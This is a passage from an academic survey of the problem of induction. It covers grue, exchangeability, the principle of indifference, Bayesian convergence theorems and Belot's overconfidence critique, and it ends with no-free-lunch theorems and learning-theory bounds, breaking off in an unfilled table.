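John Moreland's *On Projecting Grue* (1976) also starts from a subjectivist view and accepts that nobody can rule out grue a priori. Moreland suggests that questions about which labels to extrapolate are really questions about how a sample is random. Neth's *Random Emeralds* develops a similar idea into an argument against the third premise.

Neth's model represents separately which emeralds are green and the order in which the agent sees them, whereas a sequence of colours combines the two. Sampling is random if the agent gives every order the same probability. Green is observation-independent if learning which emeralds are green would not change the agent's probabilities for the order. Neth proves that if both conditions hold, the prior is exchangeable in green.

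Exchangeability limits the prior probability of "all grue". If the switch comes after k of n emeralds, "all grue" means that the first k are green and the other n − k are blue. Exchangeability makes all C(n, k) arrangements of k green and n − k blue emeralds equally probable, so the probability of "all grue" cannot exceed 1/C(n, k). With a switch after the fifth emerald, the limit is 1/252 for ten emeralds and about one in two million for fifty. "All green" has no such limit, because there is only one way to arrange n green emeralds.

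Someone could try to run the same argument for grue, but Neth replies that grue is not observation-independent. Suppose an agent will see two emeralds in random order and gives a probability of 0.6 to both being blue and 0.4 to both being green. Let k be 1, so that a stone is grue if it is green and comes first or blue and comes second. If the agent learns that a particular stone is grue, it now gives a probability of 0.6 to that stone coming second, because blue was more likely than green. Learning that the stone is green would not have changed its probabilities for the order.

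The example does not depend on the agent leaning towards blue. In another of Neth's cases, k is again 1, and the agent knows that two of four emeralds are green and two are blue. If it learns that exactly one of the four is grue, it can infer that the grue emerald is not the first.

This seems to me the most informative of the replies, because it traces the disagreement to a belief about the world rather than a choice of vocabulary. A person can speak in terms of grue and still think that digging up a stone later does not make it more likely to be blue. But Neth says explicitly that random sampling and observation-independence are conditions on the agent's prior, so a sceptic can hold that grue is the observation-independent property and green is not. Neth rightly says this is almost like believing in magic, but he leaves open what grounds our own belief and allows that it may be "just how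 we roll".

Random sampling is also a strong assumption when the unseen cases are in the future. It requires that tomorrow's emerald could just as easily have turned up today, and a miner who has worked only the top layer of a deposit has no reason to think so. Neth can answer that he claims to cover only ideal conditions, and that the riddle seemed alarming because it arose even under those conditions.

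Even then, his conditions do not ensure that the agent will expect green. Suppose an agent is certain that exactly one of 101 emeralds is blue and has no idea when it will appear. This agent meets both conditions, and it gives "100 green, then blue" a prior probability of only 1/101. But it gives "all green" a probability of zero, so after a hundred green emeralds it is certain that the last one is blue. To expect green, the agent must also give enough prior probability to all the emeralds being green, and neither condition requires that.

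### Indifference about what explains the data

Grue is an extreme case of a general problem with the principle of indifference, under which an agent gives equal probabilities to alternatives when it has no reason to favour any. Huemer (2009), in *Explanationist Aid for the Theory of Inductive Logic*, gives an example in ordinary words. Sue drives 100 miles in between one and two hours. An agent that treats all durations in that range as equally likely gives a probability of 1/2 to her taking less than an hour and a half. But taking less than an hour and a half means averaging more than about 66.7 miles per hour, and an agent that treats all speeds from 50 to 100 miles per hour as equally likely gives that a probability of 2/3.

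Huemer proposes applying the principle to whatever is most basic in the order of explanation. Suppose someone draws a red, blue or green marble from a bag and turns on a lamp only if the marble is red. The probability that the lamp is on should be 1/3, not 1/2, because the draw explains whether the lamp is on. Likewise, Sue's speed explains how long she took, so the right answer in her case is 2/3. For emeralds, Huemer would say that an objective chance of being green explains the colours. An agent that spreads its probability evenly over the possible values of this chance will follow Laplace's rule.

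The argument works only if chances explain events. On a view that Huemer traces to Hume, laws and chances merely summarise what happens, so particular events are more basic. Indifference then gives every sequence of colours equal probability, and the agent never learns. Huemer takes this as a reason to reject the Humean view, but a sceptic about induction is unlikely to accept a theory of laws because induction needs it. Huemer also excludes "grue-like" predicates. Without that exclusion, someone could posit a stable chance of being grue, spread probability evenly over its values, and expect a blue emerald after a hundred green ones.

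Huemer can answer someone who doubts that the chance of green is stable. Suppose the agent gives stability a prior probability of just 1% and otherwise treats each emerald as a fair coin toss. A run of 20 green emeralds has probability 1/21 if the chance is stable and about one in a million if it is not. After such a run, the agent is almost sure of stability and puts the probability that the next emerald is green at about 0.95.

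Smithson, in *The Principle of Indifference and Inductive Skepticism*, replies that no sensible sceptic would choose such a weak rival. The sceptic grants that there has been a regularity and asks why it should continue. A better rival is a law on which the chance of green is stable until now and zero afterwards. It predicts the run exactly as well as the stable law, so the evidence leaves the ratio between the two unchanged. If they have prior probabilities s and t, then as the run gets longer, the probability of another green emerald approaches

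s / (s + t)

which is 1/2 if indifference makes s and t equal.

This is the grue problem again, stated as a claim about laws. I think it proves a little less than Smithson suggests, because "until now" refers to a different moment after each emerald. A single prior whose weights add up to at most 1 cannot give each of the infinitely many possible switching points as much weight as the stable law. So the sceptic can keep the prediction near 1/2 at emerald 101, or at any other chosen emerald, but not indefinitely.

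Another of Smithson's arguments avoids this difficulty. Suppose the agent is indifferent between all the ways the chance of green could vary over time. Whatever the chance has been so far, it is above 1/2 at the next moment in half of the possible continuations and below 1/2 in the other half. The agent therefore learns nothing, for the same reason as the agent that gave every sequence of ravens equal probability. Smithson concludes that indifference, if anything, supports scepticism. Huemer could insist that a stable chance should get a substantial prior probability of its own, and most scientists would agree with him, but indifference does not explain why it should.

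### Facts about the subject matter

John Norton thinks searches for a neutral starting point are bound to fail. According to his material theory of induction, facts about a particular subject license inductions about it, and no universal rule does. For emeralds, the relevant facts might be that traces of certain metals give the stones their colour, and that a stone's chemistry does not depend on when someone digs it up.

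In *No Place to Stand*, Norton illustrates the problem by imagining ten simple hypotheses and a hundred complicated ones that all fit the data about equally well. If an agent divides its probability equally between the two groups, each simple hypothesis gets 1/20 and each complicated one 1/200. If it divides its probability equally among all 110, the simple ones have no advantage. The probability calculus allows either choice.

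Norton also has a general result about methods in which the strength of inductive support depends only on logical relations between propositions. Such a method must treat the most specific propositions alike, because they all stand in the same logical relations. But we can always make them more specific, for example by dividing "X is in Boston" into separate claims about each part of Boston. He argues that, with suitable divisions, the strengths of support never settle unless the method gives the same strength to everything. We could stop dividing by declaring one language preferred, but that brings in an inductive assumption from outside the calculation.

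The usual objection is that this starts a regress. We know that metals colour emeralds only because chemists have tested some samples and generalised, and a grue-like version of the chemistry fits those samples equally well. Norton accepts that the licensing facts are contingent and that we learn them by further induction. His theory describes well how a working chemist, who already knows a great deal, decides what to extrapolate, but it is much less useful to an agent choosing its first prior.

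### Patterns in the order

As we saw, an agent whose prior is exchangeable in green never detects an alternation such as GBGBGBGB. A grue-like label would help. Call an emerald "regular" if it is odd-numbered and green or even-numbered and blue. Every emerald in this sequence is regular, so after ten of them, an agent that applies Laplace's rule to regular emeralds gives a probability of 11/12 that the next will be regular too. But if all the emeralds were green, the same agent would count half of them as regular and stay near 1/2. So a ban on labels that mention position would exclude some useful ones, but an agent that adopts such a label may miss a pattern as simple as every emerald being green.

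A weaker symmetry, called partial or Markov exchangeability, allows an agent to learn both patterns. Zaman (1984), in *Urn Models for Markov Exchangeability*, credits the idea to de Finetti. The agent counts transitions, such as how often blue follows green. It must give two sequences the same probability if they start with the same colour and have the same transition counts. For example, GGBGB and GBGGB both start with green, and each has one step from green to green, two from green to blue and one from blue to green. GGGBB has the same number of green emeralds but different transitions, so the agent may give it a different probability.

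*De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains* (Diaconis and Freedman, 1980) proves the counterpart of de Finetti's theorem for Markov chains, in which the probability of the next outcome depends only on the present one. For recurrent processes, which are certain to keep returning to their starting state, a prior is partially exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. An agent with such a prior reasons as if a coin toss decided each emerald's colour, with one biased coin used after a green emerald and another after a blue one, and it is unsure of both biases.

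If it spreads its probability evenly and independently over the two biases, it applies Laplace's rule to each coin separately. After a blue emerald,

P(next is green) = (n_BG + 1) / (n_BG + n_BB + 2)

where n_BG is the number of times green has followed blue and n_BB the number of times blue has. The table gives the probability of the colour that continues each pattern after 20 emeralds. The last column is for an agent that applies the same rule to what has followed each pair of colours.

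| Pattern | Counts colours | Counts transitions | Counts what follows each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| GGGG… | 21/22 | 20/21 | 19/20 |
| GBGB… | 1/2 | 10/11 | 10/11 |
| GGBBGGBB… | 1/2 | 5/11 | 5/6 |

Counting transitions costs the agent very little when every emerald is green, and it lets the agent learn the alternation.

Partial exchangeability does not rule out grue, though. An agent that is certain of 100 green emeralds followed only by blue ones has a partially exchangeable prior, because no other sequence that starts with green has the same transition counts. Diaconis and Freedman's theorem does not apply to this prior because the theorem requires recurrence, and the process never returns to green. An agent that assumes recurrence rules out a permanent switch in advance.

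An agent that counts transitions also fails on GGBBGGBB, where each colour follows a blue emerald about half the time. It needs to look two emeralds back. *Nonparametric Bayesian assessment of the order of dependence for binary sequences* (2004) uses partial exchangeability of order k, which allows the next outcome to depend on the last k, and infers k from the data. But for any fixed k, the agent will miss a pattern of k + 1 green emeralds followed by k + 1 blue ones, because a run of k greens is followed by green as often as by blue. A larger k also requires more data, because the agent has to learn separately what follows each of the 2^k possible histories. And some patterns can't be captured by any fixed k. Suppose the emeralds in positions 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on are green and the rest are blue. However large k is, k blue emeralds in a row are sometimes followed by a green one and sometimes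 by another blue one, although the rule takes only a few words to state.

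## Convergence theorems and their limits

After a hundred green emeralds, an agent that counts green ones and an agent that counts grue ones make opposite predictions about the next one. Many Bayesians reply that such disagreements are temporary, because enough evidence will swamp any difference in priors. Cisewski, Kadane and colleagues, in *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, trace this defence to the statistician Leonard Savage, who used it in 1954 against critics who thought Bayesian statistics too subjective for science. Savage considered several investigators who all give some weight to each hypothesis on a finite list. If they share a growing random sample, each can be almost certain in advance that they will all become confident in the true hypothesis. Other theorems don't require a finite list or random sampling.

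### An agent's certainty that it will learn

According to the best known of these theorems, a Bayesian agent is certain that its probabilities will converge to the true answer to any question that an endless run of observations would settle. The American mathematician Joseph Doob published the general result in 1953, and Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, set it out exactly. Let x be an infinite sequence of observations and h_n its first n terms. Let I_H(x) be 1 if the hypothesis H is true of x and 0 if it is false. Then for every such H,

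P{x : P(H | h_n) → I_H(x) as n → ∞} = 1

The agent must update by conditionalisation, and the whole sequence must settle whether H is true. Coin tosses, for example, cannot settle whether the coin is a nickel or a dime. The prior must also be countably additive, which means that when a possibility is divided into an endless list of separate cases, the probabilities of the cases add up to the probability of the whole. In 1982 Haim Gaifman and Marc Snir proved a similar theorem for hypotheses written in a formal logical language, provided that the evidence would eventually distinguish any two possible worlds.

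The convergence theorems depend mainly on countable additivity. Suppose an agent has Haldane's prior, split equally between "all ravens are black" and Laplace's even spread. Before seeing any ravens, it gives "the first 99 ravens are black" a probability of 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/100 = 0.505. So it thinks there is only a 0.5% chance that the first 99 ravens will be black and a later one will not. Observing 99 ravens settles whether the first 99 are black, and the agent thinks it comes very close to settling whether they all are. With a countably additive prior, every hypothesis H about the infinite sequence can be approximated as closely as desired by a hypothesis about finitely many observations. The agent therefore expects to be nearly right about H once it has seen enough. An agent that conditionalises also cannot expect its probability for H to rise or fall, and a further argument from this fact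 shows that the probability converges on almost every sequence.

### Sequences with a probability of zero

The "probability 1" in Doob's theorem is the agent's own probability. The failure set for H is the set of sequences on which the agent's probability for H does not converge to the truth. The theorem guarantees that the agent assigns this set probability zero, but the set may still contain sequences that are really possible, including the actual one.

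An agent that uses only Laplace's rule can never come to believe that all ravens are black. The failure set for that hypothesis contains only the sequence in which every raven is black, and the agent assigns that sequence probability zero.

The same agent is certain that the proportion of black ravens will settle to some limit. Suppose it sees one black raven, then two white, four black, eight white, and so on. The proportion of black ravens swings between about 1/3 and 2/3 without end, yet the agent remains certain that it will settle. Gong and colleagues call a sequence deceptive if it makes an agent's probability converge to certainty in a falsehood. They add that the agent cannot distinguish this certainty from justified certainty by introspection. If an agent gives every finite run of observations nonzero probability, then for any hypothesis that it starts out certain of, and that could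 be false, the failure set consists entirely of deceptive sequences.

### When two agents come to agree

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a theorem in 1962 about agreement between agents. A prior Q is absolutely continuous with respect to a prior P if every event that has probability 0 under P also has probability 0 under Q. In other words, the agent with prior P has not ruled out anything that the agent with prior Q takes seriously. After n shared observations, we can measure the disagreement between the two agents by the largest gap between their probabilities for any event at all:

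d_n = sup_E |P(E | h_n) − Q(E | h_n)|

If both priors are countably additive and Q is absolutely continuous with respect to P, then d_n converges to zero with Q-probability 1. If each prior is absolutely continuous with respect to the other, both agents assign probability 1 to their opinions merging.

Suppose Anna and Ben watch tosses of a coin whose chance of heads is 0.7. Anna divides her probability equally among chances of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, while Ben considers only 0.5 and 0.6. The table gives their opinions before any toss and after 70 heads in 100.

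| Chance of heads | Anna, before | Anna, after | Ben, before | Ben, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1/3 | under 0.001 | 1/2 | 0.002 |
| 0.6 | 1/3 | 0.10 | 1/2 | 0.998 |
| 0.7 | 1/3 | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |

Ben's prior is absolutely continuous with respect to Anna's, so he is certain at the start that they will come to agree. Anna's prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to his, because she gives a probability of 1/3 to the frequency of heads settling at 0.7 and he gives it none. She therefore thinks there is one chance in three that they will never agree, and they never do. Ben's probability for heads converges to 0.6. Their disagreement about whether the long-run frequency is 0.7 grows towards the maximum of 1. Ben conditionalises correctly at every step and remains certain that he is converging to the truth.

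The theorem also applies if one of the two "agents" is the process that generates the data. If a prior gives the true process positive weight, then any event with probability 0 under the prior also has probability 0 under the process. The agent's predictions therefore converge to the true chances with probability 1, now measured by those chances. Sterkenburg uses this version to show that a mixture of hypotheses learns whichever of them is true. This assurance is stronger than Doob's because it also assumes realisability, which Ben's prior does not satisfy.

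### Finitely and infinitely many outcomes

Ben could protect himself by spreading his probability over every possible chance of heads. A prior has full support if it gives positive probability to every open region of hypotheses, which for a coin means every interval of chances, however narrow. Suppose that repeated trials are independent, with fixed chances and a finite number of possible outcomes. Belot (2013), in *Bayesian Orgulity*, reports David Freedman's 1963 proof that if the agent's prior has full support, its opinion will concentrate ever more tightly around the true chances, with probability 1 under those chances, whatever they are. Statisticians call a prior that guarantees this convergence consistent. Laplace's even spread is consistent for coins even though it gives each exact chance a probability of zero.

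This result fails when the number of possible outcomes is infinite. Suppose an ornithologist records the size of each flock of ravens, with no upper limit. Each hypothesis then assigns a probability to every possible size. Freedman showed that for any two such hypotheses, there is a prior that gives positive probability to every region around the first, yet makes the agent ever more confident of the second if the first is true. This is roughly because hypotheses can closely match the true probabilities for all flocks of up to a thousand birds and still be badly wrong about larger ones. The prior's weight near the truth may all lie on such hypotheses, and the occasional huge flock will count heavily against them.

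Freedman's 1965 follow-up implies that this behaviour is typical in a technical sense. A set is nowhere dense if every open region contains a smaller open region that includes none of the set. A set is meagre if it is a union of nowhere dense sets that can be listed one by one, and a property is typical if the cases that lack it form a meagre set. When there are infinitely many outcomes, a typical prior has full support but is consistent only for a meagre set of hypotheses. Some priors are nevertheless consistent for every hypothesis, and Belot notes that closely related priors generalise Carnap's continuum. So an ornithologist can choose a prior that will let her learn the truth about flocks, but full support alone does not guarantee that a prior will do this.

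### Belot's charge of overconfidence

Belot thinks Doob's theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians. His main example is an agent that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s, one digit at a time, and has to judge whether the sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number, meaning that the digits eventually repeat the same block for ever. No finite stretch of digits can settle this, because any stretch could be followed by digits that eventually repeat or by digits that never do.

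Belot sets a low bar for success. If the number is rational, the agent's probability that it is rational must eventually stay at or above 1/2, and if it is irrational, that probability must eventually stay below 1/2. He calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some further digits would bring the probability to at least 1/2 and others would bring it below. He shows that someone who knows an open-minded agent's prior can always fool the agent by showing it digits that suggest a rational number until it is convinced, then irregular digits until it changes its mind, and repeating this indefinitely.

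*For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision* (Weatherson 2015) describes a prior that makes this easy to calculate. It considers the slightly simpler question of whether the sequence repeats one block from the first digit. The prior puts half its probability on the digits being fair coin tosses and half on repeating sequences. Within the second half, each block of k digits that is not itself a shorter block repeated gets a share of 1/(2^(2k) − 1), so the sequence of all 0s gets 1/3. The table shows how an agent with this prior responds to one attempt to fool it.

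| Digits so far | Probability that the sequence repeats |
|---|---|
| None | 0.5 |
| Ten 0s | 0.997 |
| Ten 0s, then a 1 | 0.001 |
| Those eleven digits three times | 0.9995 |
| The same, then a 1 | less than one in a billion |

The deceiver now treats all 34 digits as a new block, shows it three times, breaks the pattern with another 1, and continues this way. The sequence never settles into a repeating pattern, but the agent keeps becoming almost certain that it has. The agent's prior probability for this sequence was zero.

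Every prior has infinitely many failures on Belot's question, and any initial run of digits can continue in a way that leads to failure. For an open-minded prior, failure is typical in the technical sense. The agent that gives every sequence the same probability is certain that the number is irrational, so it fails only on rational numbers. It has fewer failures than an open-minded agent, but it avoids them by never learning anything about the question.

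Belot accepts that none of this makes Bayesians worse off than anyone else, since similar results hold for every method of guessing. He objects to their confidence. An agent might choose a prior as the best available and still think it possible that its beliefs will fail to converge to the truth, but by Doob's theorem it must assign that possibility probability zero.

A Bayesian could dismiss the failures as sceptical fantasies, like the hypothesis that an evil demon is making up the data. Belot replies that in this problem observation eventually refutes every false hypothesis about what the sequence is, so the failures are not sceptical fantasies in the usual sense. Nor would it help to ban open-minded priors. Suppose an agent announces the probability of snow each day, and it snows exactly when that probability is below 1/2. On all the days when the agent thought snow unlikely, it snowed.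 Yet every Bayesian forecaster is certain at the outset that its forecasts will match the frequencies in the long run. (Hilary Putnam's diagonal argument against Carnap relies on the same trick.)

### Whether the failures deserve any probability

Belot's argument depends on the claim that it is reasonable to give the failure set some probability, which he supports by pointing out that the set is topologically large. Cisewski and colleagues reply that topological size is a poor guide to what anyone should believe. In a topologically typical sequence of coin tosses, the frequency of heads repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to both 0 and 1. The sequences in which it settles at 1/2 form a meagre set, but anyone who models the coin as fair must give that set probability 1, by the law of large numbers. If every topologically typical property had to have positive probability, nobody could believe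 that a coin was fair.

Nielsen and Stewart, in *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity*, reply that Belot's critics attack a stronger premise than he needs. The critics dispute that an agent must always give a typical failure set positive probability, but Belot need only hold that it is sometimes permitted to do so. Nielsen and Stewart compare his argument to one of de Finetti's against countable additivity. De Finetti thought it reasonable to regard a lottery with one ticket for every whole number as fair. A countably additive agent cannot do this, because equal probabilities for the tickets would add up to either zero or infinity, not one. De Finetti argued that a theory of rationality should allow this opinion, not that everyone must hold it.

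This is a fairer reading of Belot, but he must still explain why topological size should count in favour of an opinion. Nielsen and Stewart cite Simon Huttegger for the reply that topology is irrelevant to epistemology, and say they have a good deal of sympathy with it. There is also a less suspicious reason for the agent's certainty. A countably additive agent will learn the truth if a sequence to which it gives positive probability occurs, so no such sequence can be among its failures. If it becomes worried about a particular sequence that would fool it, it can give that sequence a little probability, though others will then fool it instead. Belot can still object that the agent knows there are other failures and cannot give all of them together even a one-in-a-million chance.

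### Giving up countable additivity or a single prior

Adam Elga replied to Belot in 2016 that Bayesians can have this modesty if they require probabilities to add up only over finite lists. In his example, an agent is unsure which of two strange coins it is watching. The first behaves over any finite number of tosses like a coin with a 1/10 chance of heads, but its long-run frequency of heads is 9/10. The second does the reverse. We can picture the coin's bias switching at some unknown toss, with the agent giving each particular toss zero probability of being the one where it switches. If the agent sees heads about a tenth of the time, it becomes confident that the long-run frequency is 9/10, and it is wrong if heads keeps coming up a tenth of the time forever.

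Cisewski and colleagues dispute Elga's analysis because his agent is certain at every stage that the switch is still to come, so it never expects to reach the point where its confidence would be misplaced. In their variant, which avoids this problem, the coin is fair until the switch and afterwards has a chance of heads of either 1/10 or 9/10. The agent's probability for each long-run frequency then stays at 1/2 whatever it sees. This agent does not expect to learn the truth, but it is a poor example of inquiry.

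Nielsen and Stewart show that Elga's strategy works much more widely. Given any ordinary prior, they construct a finitely additive one that agrees with it on every event that finitely many observations would settle, but gives probability 1 to every typical property. If they start from the fair-coin prior, the new agent still thinks every finite run of tosses as likely as a fair coin would make it, yet is certain that the frequency of heads will swing between almost 0 and almost 1 forever.

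The construction also shows that replacing a prior with its modest twin makes little practical difference. A prediction about the next toss is a ratio of the probabilities of two finite runs, and both priors give finite runs the same probabilities. Agents with the two priors therefore make the same predictions at every stage, although one is certain that the frequency will settle and the other is certain that it will not. Gong and colleagues add that these modest priors still have deceptive failure sets for some hypotheses. They argue that if an agent is bound to become certain of an answer whether or not the answer is right, admitting beforehand that it might be wrong makes no difference to what it later does.

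Weatherson accepts Belot's argument against agents with a single prior, and proposes representing an agent's opinion by a set of priors. Each prior in his set gives half its weight to the prior in the table and half to sequences that would fool that prior, and the members differ in how they distribute the second half. The set succeeds only if there is a time after which all its members stay on the right side of 1/2. Each member assigns probability 1 to its own success, but at least 1/2 to the set's failure. Weatherson compares this to a parliament that is less presumptuous than any of its members would be if they ruled alone.

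This shows that open-mindedness and modesty are compatible, which is all Weatherson claims for it. He concedes that nobody could rationally adopt this set of priors. The set also stops being modest if the digits repeat a block twice and begin a third repetition, because its members then all agree and it behaves like a single, immodest prior. He sketches a repair but does not work it out fully.

### Finite samples

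All these certainties are about the limit. At any finite stage, an ordinary Bayesian agent can be as modest as Belot would like. In one of Weatherson's examples, an agent will see the first of three digits and then judge whether the three contain more 1s than 0s. If it gives all eight sequences equal probability, it gives probability 3/4 to its credence being on the right side of 1/2 after that first digit. Similarly, the agent that gave "all ravens are black" half its prior could work out beforehand how likely the first 99 were to mislead it. Such calculations can be useful, but their reliability depends on the agent's prior.

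Neither Doob's theorem nor Blackwell and Dubins's gives a number of observations after which the agent will be close to the truth. Regret bounds, by contrast, hold after any number of observations. Suppose Ben corrects his mistake and assigns a prior probability of one in a million to a 0.7 chance of heads, dividing the rest almost equally between 0.5 and 0.6. He now satisfies the condition for learning the truth. But if the coin's chance of heads is 0.7, each toss on average favours 0.7 over 0.6 only slightly, and he will typically need about 610 tosses before he thinks the two equally likely. With a prior probability of 10^−100, he would need about 10,600. However large the number of tosses, a small enough positive prior probability would typically require more.

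The two agents that disagreed about emeralds satisfy Blackwell and Dubins's condition in both directions. One applies Laplace's rule to green and the other to grue, with the switch after emerald 100. Given the first hundred colours, each treats the later emeralds as tosses of a coin whose bias could be anything, so they rule out the same events. Each is therefore certain that they will eventually agree. If every emerald is green, they disagree almost completely about emerald 101. After a thousand emeralds, the agent that counts green ones gives the next a probability of about 0.999 of being green, and the agent that counts grue ones gives it about 0.90. If the switch came after the millionth emerald instead, both would be just as certain of eventual agreement, but they would disagree even more sharply about emerald 1,000,001.

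## No-free-lunch theorems and guarantees relative to a class

Convergence theorems concern the limit of infinite data, but a learner usually has to predict from a finite sample. No-free-lunch theorems show how little anyone can prove about such predictions without assumptions. The best-known ones, from the 1990s, imply that a learner that does better than guessing in some possible situations must do worse than guessing in others.

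### Counting the functions that fit

*Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives a version that needs only counting. An unknown function f maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. A learner sees that f(4) = 4, f(8) = 8 and f(11) = 11, and has to predict f(0).

Such a function is just a list of 19 values. The data fix three of them, and each of the other 16 could be any of 19 numbers, so 19^16 functions fit the data, or about 288 quintillion. If we also require f(0) to be 7, 15 values remain free and 19^15 functions fit. The count is the same for every other value of f(0), so any prediction of f(0) is wrong for 18 out of every 19 functions that fit the data. This is true however the learner uses the data, because all these functions produce the same data and so lead it to the same prediction.

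Most people would guess that f(0) = 0, because f(x) = x fits. But so does

f(x) = x + (x − 4)(x − 8)(x − 11)

if we keep only the remainder after dividing by 19, and this function gives f(0) = 9. One might object that it is a cubic, and that cubics are flexible enough to fit almost anything. That is true. There are 130,321 polynomials of degree three or less here, and the 19 of them that fit the data predict each value of f(0) exactly once. Straight lines do settle the question, since only f(x) = x fits out of the 361 functions of the form ax + b. However, there are also 361 functions of the form x³ − 4x² + ax + b, and the only one of those that fits predicts 9.

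The second class was built around the data, and it looks that way. Ebtekar and colleagues ask why it looks tailored when the first class does not. The formal situation is symmetrical, since each class would have had the same 1/19 chance of containing a perfect fit if the three values had been random.

### Wolpert's average over targets

David Wolpert's 1996 theorem is a similar result about averages. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) introduces it with the example of someone who predicts each morning whether the oatmeal will be tasty. Over three mornings, there are eight possible histories. Any rule that predicts each morning from the previous ones makes no mistakes on one history, one mistake on three, two mistakes on another three, and three mistakes on the last. Averaged over the eight histories, every rule is therefore wrong half the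 time, including the rule that predicts tomorrow will be unlike today.

Wolpert's theorem is about classification. A target is a true assignment of labels to cases, possibly with some randomness. If there are two labels, and we average evenly over all targets and over the samples a learner might see, then for every learning algorithm

average error on cases outside the sample = 1/2

Wolpert concluded that all algorithms are equivalent on average. Cross-validation tests several algorithms on data held back from training and keeps the best. In Wolpert's view, it is no more justified than "anti-cross-validation", which keeps the worst.

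This conclusion depends on weighting all targets equally. That is equivalent to a prior that gives every sequence the same probability, and an agent with that prior never learns. Sterkenburg and Grünwald cite an early reply by Rao and colleagues, who described this case as a universe "in which learning is impossible". Wolpert answered that as many weightings favour algorithm A over algorithm B as the reverse, so the even weighting represents the average case. But this answer treats all weightings alike, just as the even weighting treats all targets alike. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reply that Wolpert needs to justify his weights, and this seems right, because a claim about average performance depends on the weights used.

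The result also depends on how we score mistakes. Suppose a wrong prediction of f(0) costs the distance between the predicted value and the true one. Averaged over all the functions that fit, predicting 9 costs about 4.7 and predicting 0 costs 9. (This isn't learning, since 9 would be the best prediction whatever the data had been.)

Sterkenburg and Grünwald defend a weaker statement that needs no weights: every algorithm that takes only data as input does badly in some situation where another algorithm does well. In a textbook version by Shalev-Shwartz and Ben-David, if the sample covers at most half of the possible cases, every algorithm has an expected error of at least 1/4 on some target for which another algorithm makes no errors. The other algorithm may be one that always outputs the right answer to this particular problem.

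Belot proved related results for computable predictors of binary sequences. Every such predictor has a rival that succeeds wherever it does and in further cases too, so some predictors are strictly better than others, but none is best. Every such predictor also has an "evil twin" that succeeds only where the original fails.

### Learning from earlier problems

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the counting theorem also applies when people defend a bias by pointing to its record, as they often do. An example is the argument that straight lines seem reasonable to try on the next problem because they have worked on many earlier ones.

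Suppose a learner has seen the complete functions from ten earlier problems and must predict the eleventh. If we number the 19^19 possible functions, the learner's task is to predict a number from a problem's position in the list, given the first ten values. The original theorem applies to this task too, with larger numbers. Each of the 19^19 functions is equally common in eleventh place among all the ways the list could continue. Even if all ten earlier functions were f(x) = x, that is a reason to expect f(x) = x again only if the learner already expects problems to resemble each other.

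Evolution is no way round this if it starts with no knowledge. Ebtekar and colleagues imagine an infinite population of creatures, each born with a fixed function from a set of 19 numbers to itself. Each day brings a new input x, and a creature survives only if its function returns x. Natural selection is then equivalent to conditionalisation, with the initial population as the prior. If that population contains every function in equal proportions and the first three inputs are 4, 8 and 11, only 1/19 of the remaining creatures survive day four, which is no better than chance.

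A small change to the initial population makes a large difference to survival. Suppose one creature in a thousand starts with f(x) = x and the rest are spread evenly over all the functions. If the fourth input is 0, about 88% of the remaining creatures survive. If the one in a thousand instead starts with the cubic that predicts 9 for that input, only 0.7% survive, which is much worse than chance.

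So experience alone cannot supply the first bias. A learner needs some rule for applying lessons from old problems to new ones. It may have learned that rule from still older problems, but then it needed a rule for learning from those, and eventually we reach a rule it did not learn. The example also shows that the first bias can be slight, provided it is in the right direction. Ebtekar and colleagues suggest that life began with such a bias, because molecules arrange themselves into simple computing devices more often than into complicated ones. If so, this helps to explain how evolution started, but it does not show that such a bias had to suit the world.

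Testing guesses on fresh data doesn't remove the need for a bias either. Suppose a learner picks functions at random from those that fit, tests each on two more inputs, and stops when one passes. The chosen function fits five points, but its other 14 values are as random as before.

### One fixed source of data

We can prove much more if we assume that the training cases and the new cases are independent draws from one fixed source. Take a spam filter and let h be a rule for sorting messages. Its true error L(h) is the probability that it misclassifies a new message, and its observed error L_S(h) is the proportion of the m training messages that it misclassifies. For a rule chosen before seeing the data, Hoeffding's inequality says that

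P( L(h) > L_S(h) + ε ) ≤ e^(−2mε²)

With 10,000 messages, the chance that the true error exceeds the observed error by more than 0.02 is at most about 1 in 3,000. But a learner chooses its rule after seeing the data. If it has a million rules to choose from, the inequality allows more than 300 of them to look that much better than they are, and a learner that picks the best-looking rule may well pick one of these.

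Uniform convergence deals with this problem by controlling all the rules at once. A class of rules has the property if, for every margin ε and every failure probability δ, some sample size is large enough that, whatever the source is,

P( |L_S(h) − L(h)| ≤ ε for every h in the class ) ≥ 1 − δ

The learner can then choose whichever rule fits best and trust its observed error to within ε. A class has this property if and only if its capacity, or flexibility, is finite (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn 2026, *Benign Interpolation and Occam's Razor*). When there are two labels, the measure of capacity is the VC dimension, which is the largest number of cases that the class can label in every possible way.

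This guarantee concerns the gap between observed and true error, so it can hold even when both are high. Sterkenburg and colleagues separate two ways a learner can do badly. Its estimation error is how much worse its chosen rule is than the best rule in the class, and its approximation error is how bad that best rule is. Uniform convergence controls only the estimation error, which is why it is compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If the labels are random, a small class will fit a large sample badly, and the learner will correctly predict high error on new messages too.

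The theory also does not favour one small class over another of the same size. Ebtekar and colleagues point out that adding the same fixed function to every member of a class does not change the standard measures of its flexibility. The class x³ − 4x² + ax + b is the class ax + b with x³ − 4x² added to each member, so both get the same guarantee. They conclude that it seems possible to prove that a learner will not overfit (do much better on the training data than on new data) or that it will not underfit (fail to fit even the training data), but not both.

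### Weighting the hypotheses

A learner can also consider an endless list of rules if it gives each one a weight P(h) before seeing the data, with the weights adding up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule on the list satisfies

L(h) ≤ L_S(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) )

To prove this, we allow the bound for each rule h to fail with probability δ × P(h). Setting this equal to e^(−2mε²) and solving for ε gives the square root above. The probability that the bound fails for at least one rule is at most the sum of these allowances, which is at most δ.

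The table gives the margin for 10,000 training messages and δ = 0.05.

| Prior weight of the rule | Margin |
|---|---|
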